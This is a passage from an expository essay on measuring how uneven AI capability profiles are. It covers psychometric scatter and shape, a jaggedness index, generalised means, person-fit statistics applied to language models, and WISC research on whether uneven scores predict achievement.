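# Measuring how uneven AI abilities are, and what unevenness says about the risk of deployment

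## What an uneven capability profile is

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are good at some things and bad at others, often not the ones people expect. In 2026 they contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In the same year, models from several companies failed to correctly count the four mugs without steam in a picture of coffee mugs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report both results in *Humanity's First Exam*. The second comes from a test they built at Google DeepMind from questions that most people find easy.

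This unevenness is often called jaggedness. It matters because people decide where to use a system partly from what they have seen it do, and most would expect a system that can help with research mathematics to be able to count mugs. Psychologists have studied uneven test scores in people since the middle of the twentieth century, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Elevation, scatter and shape

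A capability profile is a system's scores on several abilities or tasks, all on a common scale. The same system can look even or uneven depending on which abilities or tasks are listed. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of list. A list of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, has a manageable ten to twenty headings, but their link to practical work is uncertain for AI. A list of practical skills, such as coding, means more to users but can be very long, since one European catalogue has about 14,000 entries. A list of the tasks people use AI for comes closest to real effects, but it changes whenever the economy does.

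According to *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980), Raymond Cattell proposed in 1949 to split the information in a profile into level, scatter and shape. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser gave the division its usual form in 1953. Elevation, their word for level, is the average of the scores. Scatter is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each score and that average. *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), a set of workshop slides, gives an equivalent formula, the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of the number of scores. Scatter defined this way grows as tests are added, so it suits comparisons between profiles of equal length. Many later writers use the plain standard deviation instead. Shape is what remains after differences in elevation and scatter are removed.

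Four invented systems, with four scores each, make the division concrete.

| System | Mathematics | Coding | Reading images | Following instructions | Elevation | Scatter (1953 formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 31.6 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 31.6 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 15.8 |
| D | 95 | 85 | 65 | 55 | 75 | 31.6 |

C is a flatter version of A, and D is A with fifteen points added to every score, so all three have the same shape. A and B have the same average score and are equally uneven by any measure of scatter, but a hospital that wanted help with X-ray images would do better with B.

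Writers disagree slightly about what shape means. Budescu follows a convention that reduces it to rank order, which leaves 24 possible shapes for four scores. By that rule, a system with scores of 75, 70, 65 and 30 has the same shape as A, although its scores are fairly even except for one that is much lower. Cronbach and Gleser's definition distinguishes the two systems. That seems better for AI, since a user would want to know about a single severe weakness.

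### Three kinds of unevenness

The table shows unevenness across abilities. Kelly and colleagues found a lot of it on their exam, where 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A buyer who knew this could avoid using the system on pictures.

A system can also be uneven within one ability, passing hard items and failing easy ones. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives an example using the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles into order. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solved games, and it then solved all but two of 3,000 new boards in random order. But on a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It also lost on a board that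 was already in order. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability above 97 percent, so its confidence could not be used to detect these errors.

The cause was the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within twenty moves of the solution, and the training data contained almost none of these. The model did well on the kinds of boards that were common in training, not on those with few steps left, which people find easy. It is a toy model with a single skill, so the experiment explains how such a reversal can happen but not how often it happens in commercial systems.

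A model's performance can also be uneven across prompts that a person would treat as the same. Melanie Mitchell describes an older example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school word problems, such as that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were rather small, and the models they tested did substantially worse. The Google DeepMind exam tests current models for the same weakness. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on single attempts. Under a stricter rule, which requires success across repeated runs and across the variations, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best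 of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97 to the fourth power). The researchers also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so scores on easy questions in general would presumably be higher.

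An index of scatter uses one average score per ability, so it measures only unevenness across abilities. A system that scores 90 percent on each of four tests has zero scatter. But if the questions it gets wrong are the easiest ones on every test, or arbitrary rewordings, its users will still call it jagged, with good reason.

### Uneven compared with what

Raw percentages cannot show that a profile is uneven. A system that scores 90 percent in arithmetic and 40 percent in physics may be weak in physics, or the physics test may just be harder. Most writers compare the system's scores with people's. Morris and colleagues subtract the human average on a test from the model's score, then divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how much people differ. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with a human average of 6.24, which put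 it 1.99 standard deviations above average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles with a human average of 64.2 percent, it scored 41 percent, which put it 1.02 standard deviations below average.

The shape of the profile depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics average comes from a strong group, which Morris and colleagues acknowledge is an expert baseline. Compared with ordinary adults, the same model would score even higher in mathematics, and its profile would be more jagged. The date matters too. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 percent on the same puzzles, above the human average, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on a later series in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Puzzles of this kind are no longer a good example of an AI blind spot, though they were often used as one.

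People are also uneven in their abilities, so Morris and colleagues count a model as smooth when its peaks and valleys match those of people in aggregate. They use "jaggedness" to mean departure from this human pattern. But once every test is scored in human standard deviations, the average person scores zero on all of them, which is a flat profile that hardly any real person shares. A good accountant with a poor sense of direction, for example, has uneven scores on this scale too. To say that an AI system is unusually jagged, one would need to know how much individual people's scores vary across tests, as well as how far the system's profile is from flat.

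Mitchell argues in a Yale Review essay that the difference is instead that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. If that is right, it is the more serious problem, because users assume every day that an AI that does one task well will do similar tasks well. How far the claim holds for current models is open to testing.

### Where the word comes from

The observation that AI abilities are uneven is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation, while basic perception takes a great deal. The word "jagged" came into use in September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues published an experiment with management consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside AI's reach and others, seemingly about as hard,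 outside it. O'Toole (2026) traces what happened next in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy offered "jagged intelligence" as a new coinage, with the example of a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he had perhaps seen it before.

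The term "jaggedness" has held up better than the examples used to illustrate it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, holds that jaggedness in Anthropic's newest model is no longer a matter of simple errors. Mollick had the model rebuild a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. Asked for something beautiful, the model then produced a children's game with bells to ring. It detected neither fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. These are the impressions of two heavy users, and the mug-counting results show that simple errors still occur. But the best models make them on only 2 to 4 percent of single attempts, even on questions that have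 caused trouble before, so an ordinary user may go a long time without seeing one.

### Reliability, validity and incremental validity

Psychologists have a set of checks for any test score, and a score for unevenness has to pass them too.

Reliability is the degree to which a repeat of the test, or a comparable one, would give the same result. Luck is the enemy here, and it does more damage on short tests. Brookings (2016) reproduces a comparison in which 10.8 percent of students reached the top level on a 41-question test and 13.1 percent on a 20-question one. The shorter test pushed more people to the extremes. Profiles suffer from the same effect, because luck adds scatter. Suppose a system's true success rate is 80 percent on each of four abilities, so that its real profile is flat. With 25 questions per ability, each score will typically be off by about 8 points, and the profile will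 look jagged. With 400 questions the typical error falls to 2 points. (Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" for something else, namely whether a model keeps giving correct answers. "Consistency" is a safer word for that.)

Validity concerns whether a score means what people take it to mean. Mitchell recalls a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because the malignant ones more often had a ruler in the picture, so its score was not purely a measure of diagnostic skill. For general-purpose models, the usual worry is whether benchmark scores predict performance at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of capabilities. The index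 may still rank the models correctly, but a top rank does not necessarily mean that a model is ready for the job.

Incremental validity is how much a measure improves a prediction beyond what existing measures provide. For unevenness, the existing measure is the average score. If systems with more uneven abilities fail more often only because their averages are lower, then measuring unevenness does not improve the prediction of failure.

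Davenport and Davison (2012) warn in *Quantification of Profiles* that profile types built from test scores alone need not predict anything outside the tests. They followed 10,250 American students and found that the number of courses each had taken, in eight categories from basic to advanced, accounted for 57.4 percent of the variation in final-year mathematics scores. The kind of course mattered a great deal. One student took three units of standard and advanced mathematics and scored 66, while another took four units, all at the lowest levels, and scored 35. For this pair at least, earlier achievement predicted most of the gap, since they had scored 72 and 38 in eighth grade, before they took any of the courses. The pattern of courses may therefore matter less than their final scores suggest.

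Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, expressed in units of human performance. They leave the index's relation to real-world risk to future research.

### Surprising failures and misplaced trust

A failure is surprising if the system's other results suggest it would succeed, or if a reasonable user would expect it to. These two standards can give different answers. A player who watched Bhatia's model solve thousands of scrambled boards would be astonished to see it lose on a finished one, whereas an engineer who had looked at the training data might have expected it. Kelly and colleagues built the user's standard into their exam by keeping a question only if a leading model's failure on it would look absurd beside that model's best work. A failure also stops being surprising once people expect it. If everyone knows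 that models miscount objects, a miscount is still an error and may still do harm.

Misplaced trust means relying on a system where it is unreliable, or refusing to rely on it where it is reliable. It describes what people do, so no test of the model alone can measure it. Morris and colleagues expect that users will see very strong performance in some areas and overestimate the system's minimum ability in all others. The opposite mistake is just as possible. For example, someone who has laughed at a system for miscounting mugs may later ignore its correct warning about a drug interaction.

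Both matter most where a single error can cause serious harm that is hard to undo, as in medicine or the control of a power grid. An accuracy of 97 percent is excellent for drafting emails, but in a clinic that handles a thousand cases it means thirty errors. If the errors all fall on one recognisable kind of case, the staff can send those cases to a doctor, but if they could fall anywhere, someone has to check all thousand.

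Two questions remain. The first is whether the tools psychologists use on people's scores, from indices of scatter to factor analysis (a search for the few dimensions behind many correlated tests), can measure the unevenness of AI systems. The second is whether, in high-stakes use, a more uneven system produces more surprising failures or more misplaced trust than a more even one with the same average. How uneven a profile is, where its weak points lie and whether users can see them are separate matters, and evidence about one does not settle the others. For example, a very uneven system with well-known weak points may be safer to use than a more even one whose few weak points nobody has found.

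## Indices of unevenness and how they behave

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues start their jaggedness index from scores in human standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, and μ and σ are the human average and standard deviation. They clip the result at a limit C. If C is 3, their example, every z above 3 counts as 3 and every z below −3 counts as −3. The index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, with z̄ as their average:

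J = √[ Σ (z − z̄)² / N ]

J is zero for a model that is equally far above, or equally far below, the human average on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, when half the scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower one. J equals the 1953 scatter formula divided by √N.

Their example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor on AIME and ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | AIME score (people: average 6.24, SD 3.5) | z | ARC score (people: average 64.2%, SD 22.8) | z | Average z | J |
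|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. For the older model that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50, and for the newer one (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, but its J is 0.60 lower because it gained 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.30 in mathematics. Many statistics programs divide by N − 1 instead of N, which would raise the older model's J from 1.50 to 2.13, so values of J from different sources are comparable only if they use the same divisor.

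### Ceilings and clipping

AIME has 15 questions, so the highest possible z-score on it is (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives a z-score of 1.57. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore gain up to 2.59 on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.51 on AIME. A better successor was likely to look more even, regardless of how its underlying abilities had changed.

Because the two ceilings are at different heights, a model with full marks on both tests would still have a J of 0.47. A model that got everything wrong would have a J of 0.52. As models approach full marks, J depends less on the models and more on the tests.

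Clipping can hide a peak in the same way. A model with z-scores of 6, 3, 3 and 3 has a standard deviation of 1.30, but after clipping at 3 its J is zero. Morris and colleagues clip because some AI skills are so far beyond people's that one of them could dominate the index, and because a task that no human can do would make z infinite. They concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, which would put it at 2.3 or 3.1.

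The lower limit matters more to anyone worried about failures. Suppose people average 98 percent at counting mugs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that scores 90 percent gets a z of −4, which is clipped to −3. On ARC-AGI-1, where people's scores vary much more, scoring 8 points below the human average gives a z of only −0.35. So J gives great weight to failures on tasks that nearly everyone can do. That fits the everyday idea of jaggedness, but it also makes J depend on human standard deviations that are hard to estimate when almost everyone gets full marks.

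### Measurement error, tasks and baselines

Chance variation in test scores also inflates J. Suppose a model is equally far above the human average on each of ten tasks, so that its true J is zero, and each measured z has a standard error of 0.5. Its measured J will be about 0.47 (0.5 times the square root of 9/10). If the true J is 0.5, the measured one will be about 0.69. Adding tasks does not remove this inflation, because lucky and unlucky scores both widen the spread. Longer tests reduce it, and a researcher who knows the standard errors can correct for it by subtracting their contribution from J² before taking the root. In the Gemini example, one AIME question is worth 0.29 human standard deviations, and the newer model's whole gain in mathematics is about one question.

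J also depends on which tasks are included. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were scored on nine mathematics tests, with a z of 1.99 on each, and one puzzle test, with a z of −1.02, its J would be 0.90 instead of 1.50. That is about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's J, although Gemini 2.5 Pro would be no better at puzzles than before. A set of benchmarks dominated by one kind of task can therefore make a model look smooth.

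Changing the human baseline can move J just as far. Suppose ordinary adults, unlike the strong students behind the AIME figures, averaged 1 correct answer out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (both numbers are invented). Gemini 2.5 Pro's z in mathematics would be 8.1, clipped to 3, and its J would rise to 2.01. Gemini 3 Pro would also be at the limit, so the index would no longer show its progress in mathematics. Morris and colleagues compare models with people who have no tools, and note that calculators and search engines could change the results of both models and people.

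The choice of scale is a harder problem. A standard deviation makes sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of ability, and *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that capability scores lack this property. Suppose one system scores 50 and 73 percent on two tests, and another scores 88 and 97 percent. The first is more uneven in percentage points, with a gap of 23 against 9. But the second is more uneven in log-odds, a scale that test theorists often use, with a gap of 1.5 against 1.0. Expressing scores in human standard deviations gives the scale a meaning but does not settle which system is more uneven.

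### Other measures of spread

Three invented profiles, in human standard deviations, show how J compares with the usual alternatives.

| Measure | Formula | Profile P: 2, 2, 2, −2 | Profile Q: −2, −2, −2, 2 | Profile R: 2.73, 2.73, −0.73, −0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Σz / N | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lowest score | min(z) | −2 | −2 | −0.73 |
| J | √[ Σ (z − z̄)² / N ] | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Range | max(z) − min(z) | 4 | 4 | 3.46 |
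| Median absolute deviation | median of the distances from the median | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Coefficient of variation | J / z̄ | 1.73 | −1.73 | 1.73 |

Models P, Q and R have the same J. P is a strong model with one severe weakness, and Q is a weak model with one strength. Someone who has seen P do three tasks very well might trust it with the fourth, whereas few people would trust Q with much. The average separates P from Q but not from R, whose worst scores are only a little below the human average. A hospital or a bank would want to know the lowest score and which task it belongs to, as well as the average and J.

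The range is easy to understand but depends on only two scores, and it grows with the number of tasks. With a standard error of 0.5, a perfectly flat profile will show a range of about 1.5 on ten tasks and about 2.2 on fifty.

Morris and colleagues mention the median absolute deviation as an alternative to clipping, because extreme scores barely affect it. But three of P's four scores equal the median, so its median absolute deviation is zero despite the one weak score. This makes the measure a poor choice when an outlier could hurt someone.

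The coefficient of variation expresses spread as a share of the average. It suits quantities with a true zero, such as weight, but z-scores don't have one. Computed from z-scores, the coefficient is 3.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the older model looks almost five times as uneven. On the T-scale, which psychologists get by multiplying z by 10 and adding 50, the same results give 0.27 and 0.14, and the older model looks only about twice as uneven.

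Neuropsychologists face this problem too. Nguyen and Chang (2025), in *Intraindividual standard deviation vs. Coefficient of variation*, computed both measures from 21 test scores for each of 200 older people, half of them with mild cognitive impairment. The standard deviation, the average and their interaction together predicted impairment better than the coefficient of variation alone. They conclude that researchers should not use the two measures interchangeably. The same advice seems sound for AI, because a change in the coefficient of variation doesn't show whether a model's spread or its average changed.

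### Averages that penalise weak spots

Another approach leaves spread aside and changes how the average treats low scores. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness of the same size. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a complex system is often limited by its weakest part, and replaces the average with a family of generalised means:

M(p) = [ Σ sᵖ / n ]^(1/p)

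The scores s cannot be negative, n is the number of scores, and p sets how heavily low scores count. At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and it is the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p falls further, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's overall measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

The table gives Fourati's results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, calculated from ten ability scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025. The last two rows show the results of the same formulas for the invented systems A (80, 70, 50 and 40) and C (70, 65, 55 and 50).

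| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| A | 60 | 59 | 58 | 57 | 56 | 58 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

System A is twice as uneven as C but loses hardly more than C does. GPT-5 loses more than half its score because it has a zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. The result depends heavily on that number. With a floor of one percent, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 instead of 16, and its overall score about 36 instead of 24. A test of ordinary length could not distinguish a true ability of one percent from one of a millionth.

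Fourati also simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 on memory storage. The ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean would jump from 16 to about 55. Whether that jump fairly represents progress depends on the job. An assistant that works for weeks on one project has to remember what it did, and mathematical skill cannot replace that memory, but a translation service can work without it.

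The overall score is also a poor measure of unevenness because it depends on how high the abilities are as well as how much they vary. A system that scored 24 on every ability would get the same overall score as GPT-5. One could compare the overall score with the ordinary average, but the difference and the ratio give opposite results. GPT-5's overall score is 34 points below its average and GPT-4's is only 20 points below, which makes GPT-5 look more uneven. But GPT-5's overall score is 41 percent of its average and GPT-4's is only 26 percent, which makes GPT-5 look less uneven.

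In support of the measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 58 is to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder series of visual puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent there. GPT-4's score of 7 is likewise close to its 6 percent on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because it rests on two models and two different tests, and a harder or easier test would have given other percentages. Fourati also applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks and finds that models with similar averages get different scores at low values of p. However, a low raw benchmark score may only mean that the test is hard for every model, and the formula would still count it as a weakness of the model being measured.

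### Passing hard questions and failing easy ones

None of these measures would detect the unevenness in Bhatia's puzzle solver, which passed hard problems and failed easy ones within a single ability. Psychologists look for this kind of odd pattern with person-fit statistics, which they use to find test-takers who may have cheated, guessed or stopped paying attention.

The simplest of these indices counts Guttman errors. A Guttman error is any pair of questions in which the test-taker failed the easier one and passed the harder one. If questions are ordered from easiest to hardest, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the pattern 1-1-1-0-0 has no errors, while 0-1-1-0-1 has the same total score and four errors. The failure on the first question pairs with each of the three later successes, and the failure on the fourth pairs with the success on the fifth.

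More errors are possible on a longer test, so *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* also gives a version that divides the count by its maximum, r(L − r), where r is the number of right answers and L the number of questions. Here the maximum is 3 × 2 = 6, so the second pattern scores 0.67.

Missing a very easy question is stranger than missing a fairly easy one, and a plain count treats them alike. The U3 statistic corrects this by giving more weight to errors on very easy and very hard questions, as *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* explains. Each question gets the weight w = ln[π / (1 − π)], where π is the share of test-takers who pass it. U3 is then

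U3 = (W_best − W) / (W_best − W_worst)

where W is the sum of the weights of the questions that the test-taker passed. W_best is the sum for the r easiest questions and W_worst the sum for the r hardest. Suppose the five questions have pass rates of 95, 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. The pattern 0-1-1-0-1 gets a U3 of 0.71. The pattern 1-0-0-1-1 also has three right answers and four Guttman errors, but its U3 is only 0.59, because this test-taker passed the question that almost everyone passes. For surprising failures U3 is the better guide of the two, although *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* warns that it becomes unreliable on short tests.

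A third statistic, l_z, starts from item response theory, which gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and turns the gap between them into a probability P of a right answer. If X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

l = Σ [ X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P) ]

l_z is the difference between l and the value the theory predicts, divided by the standard deviation of l. A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern is improbable for someone of that ability. According to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), Snijders showed in 2001 that l_z is not quite an ordinary z-score when the ability itself is an estimate, and proposed a correction. Researchers had long treated it as one, and so assumed that values below −1.96 would be rare.

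### A measure of generality

Person-fit statistics use only the questions' order of difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) also uses how far apart the questions are in difficulty. An agent is general, in the paper's sense, if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and little beyond it.

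Their first example shows how variance across tasks can mislead. Two invented agents take six tasks of four questions each, and both get 62.5 percent right. The first agent's scores have a variance of 0.016 across the tasks and the second's 0.203. The first looks much more even only because the six tasks happened to mix the subjects. It failed questions at every level of difficulty and got every question in one of four subject areas wrong. The second solved the easy questions and failed the hard ones, as one would expect of anyone with limited ability. J avoids part of this problem, since a hard task lowers people's scores too, but it depends just as much on how the questions are grouped.

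Their metric works with a curve, ψ(h), which gives the agent's success rate at each difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve, and spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean step:

Capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread = √[ 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Capability² ]

Generality is 1 divided by spread. If each question in the Guttman example covers one unit of difficulty, from 0 to 5, both patterns have a capability of 3. For 1-1-1-0-0, the integral of h ψ(h) is 4.5, so the spread is √(9 − 9), or zero, and generality is infinite. For 0-1-1-0-1, the integral is 8.5, so the spread is √(17 − 9), or 2.83. An agent that got 60 percent at every level would have a spread of 2.45, so the second pattern is less general than one in which difficulty has no effect. A normalised version of generality runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for the agent that gets 60 percent at every level.

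High generality is useful because it makes an agent predictable. A perfectly general agent that solves a problem also solves every easier one, so a user who knows how difficult a problem is can tell whether to expect success.

People often fall short of this ideal. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze problems to 496 people, whose average normalised generality was 0.31. About 13 percent had a negative value, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. In a test on continuing series of letters, two simple programs that relied on arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the 48 people, because they solved some difficult series and missed easy ones that followed another kind of rule. On a third benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. All these programs are far simpler than language models, so the results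 do not show how general current models are. They are still evidence against the idea that machines must be more uneven than people.

The metric's weak point is its measure of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that classify iris flowers, and measured the difficulty of each flower in two ways. The more capable programs were less general by one measure (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general by the other (0.11). There is no agreed measure of difficulty for the tasks people give to chatbots, such as drafting a contract or planning a trip.

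### Fit statistics on language models

One can order questions for language models by how hard people find them or by how hard other models find them, and the choice determines what counts as a Guttman error. If a model fails a question that people find trivial but most models get wrong, and passes questions people find harder, it has made Guttman errors under the human order but few or none under the models' order, which ranks the failed question as hard. The human order therefore suits a study of what will surprise users. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) proposes a simple check against human difficulty, the correlation between the share of people who pass each question and the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

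An early study avoided the choice by building the order into the questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, wrote 732 pairs in which the harder question requires everything the easier one does and something more. One asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and its harder twin adds two windows to each bedroom and asks for the number of windows. Their consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one:

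CS = Σ P(easy) P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

Each P is the model's chance of solving that question in a single attempt. The best model tested, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 92.2 percent, and the weakest averaged 51.0 percent.

Most of this score reflects elevation, the model's overall level of accuracy. If success on the hard question were unrelated to success on the easy one, CS would equal the model's accuracy on the easy questions. For GPT-4 Turbo in coding, that accuracy was 85.5 percent and CS was 88.1 percent, only 2.6 points higher. Yang and colleagues therefore add a relative score, which shows where CS falls between this lower bound and an estimate of the highest value that a model with the same accuracy could reach. The relative score is the better measure of whether a model is unusually inconsistent rather than just weak.

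The largest use of person-fit statistics on language models is in medicine. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 language models 1,100 multiple-choice questions on 11 topics from the American medical licensing exam. They fitted a separate item response model for each topic and computed a version of l_z for every language model on every topic. Values below −1.96, which they treat as misfit, were most common among weak models but occurred at all levels of ability, so the statistic carries information beyond accuracy.

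That information is harder to interpret. Among the weak models, misfit was concentrated in those that correctly answered at least three questions that fewer than a fifth of all models got right. On multiple-choice questions, a model can do that by guessing. Luo and colleagues also sorted the questions into levels of difficulty and looked for models that did better on one level than on the next easier one. Codex Mini, the third-best model overall, got 88.5 percent of the easiest level right and 98.1 percent of the next. That reversal is large, but their list of such models also includes reversals of 0.0 and 0.5 percentage points, which luck could easily produce. They advise extra testing of any model on the list before high-stakes use because, they say, it responds to the surface format of questions, but they concede that the cause in any given model is an open question.

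Their topic profiles illustrate the problem of measurement error. Kimi K2, which ranked about tenth, beat the leader, GPT-5, by almost one standard deviation in communication skills. But the communication score is based on only 31 questions, about half as many as most of the other scores, and Luo and colleagues advise caution with it. The standard deviation is also across the 71 models, not people, so the figure cannot be used in J.

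Fit statistics can also flag answers that are too regular. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had language models fill in questionnaires about digital skills as if they were people. Of the records on mobile devices, 53 percent of the generated ones and 37 percent of the human ones had a fit value below 0.70, which indicates a more regular pattern than the statistical model predicts. A language model that imitates people can therefore be less uneven than they are, at least on a questionnaire.

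Guttman errors can also come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, good models will fail an apparently easy question and bad ones may pass it, so every good model will have Guttman errors. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) presents a method for finding such questions. For each pair of questions, it measures how well success on one predicts success on the other, with the constraint that the prediction never falls as performance rises. It then averages the results for each question, with a minus sign where success on one question goes with failure on the other. Questions with a low average are suspect. On three AI benchmarks with known faulty questions, ranking questions by this average was consistently among the best ways to put the faulty ones first.

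But a blind spot can look like a faulty question. If strong models fail something easy that weaker models get right, the question will fit badly with the rest of the test, even though its answer key is correct and the failure is what a study of jaggedness is meant to find. Hardy and colleagues leave the decision to a human reviewer, who can tell the two apart. Luo and colleagues dropped every question that correlated too weakly with the rest of its topic, 455 of the 1,100, before they computed any fit statistics. This made their scores cleaner, but it may also have removed some of the unevenness they set out to find.

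## What uneven test scores predict in people

School psychologists and neuropsychologists have both tested whether the unevenness of a person's scores predicts anything that the average does not. School psychologists mostly find that unevenness does not help predict how well a child will read or do mathematics, but neuropsychologists find that older people with more uneven scores are more likely to develop dementia. Both findings come from large groups of people, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

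### Scatter and school achievement

The dispute in schools is mainly about the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), in which a child takes ten or more short subtests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and building patterns with blocks. Together, the scores give a full-scale IQ. In the second half of the twentieth century, Alan Kaufman and others taught psychologists to look beyond that total and base teaching advice on the pattern of high and low subtest scores. For example, low scores in arithmetic and repeating digits might be signs of a short attention span or poor hearing.

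This practice assumes that the pattern predicts how well a child does at school. Watkins and Glutting (2000), in *Incremental validity of WISC-III profile elevation, scatter, and shape information*, tested this on 1,118 ordinary students and 538 who needed special education. They predicted achievement in reading and mathematics from elevation, then added scatter and finally shape. Elevation accounted for 52 to 56 percent of the variation in achievement among ordinary students and 13 to 37 percent among those who needed special education. Scatter did not improve the prediction. Shape accounted for another 5 to 8 percent, which Watkins and Glutting considered too little to justify the practice.

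It makes sense that shape did better than scatter, since a child who is good with words will probably read better than an equally uneven child who is good at spatial puzzles. The gain of 5 to 8 percent is small compared with what elevation explains in ordinary students. It looks more useful for exceptional students, for whom elevation explained as little as 13 percent. But shape consists of many numbers, and a regression with many predictors always fits some of the chance variation in its sample, so the gain would probably be smaller in a new group of children.

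### Full-scale IQ when scores vary widely

Scatter could also matter as a sign that the average is misleading. Kaufman and Elizabeth Lichtenberger wrote in 2000 that when subtest scores vary a lot, an IQ score merely summarises diverse abilities. Many handbooks advise psychologists to disregard the full-scale IQ in such cases. If this advice is sound, full-scale IQ should predict achievement less well in children with uneven scores.

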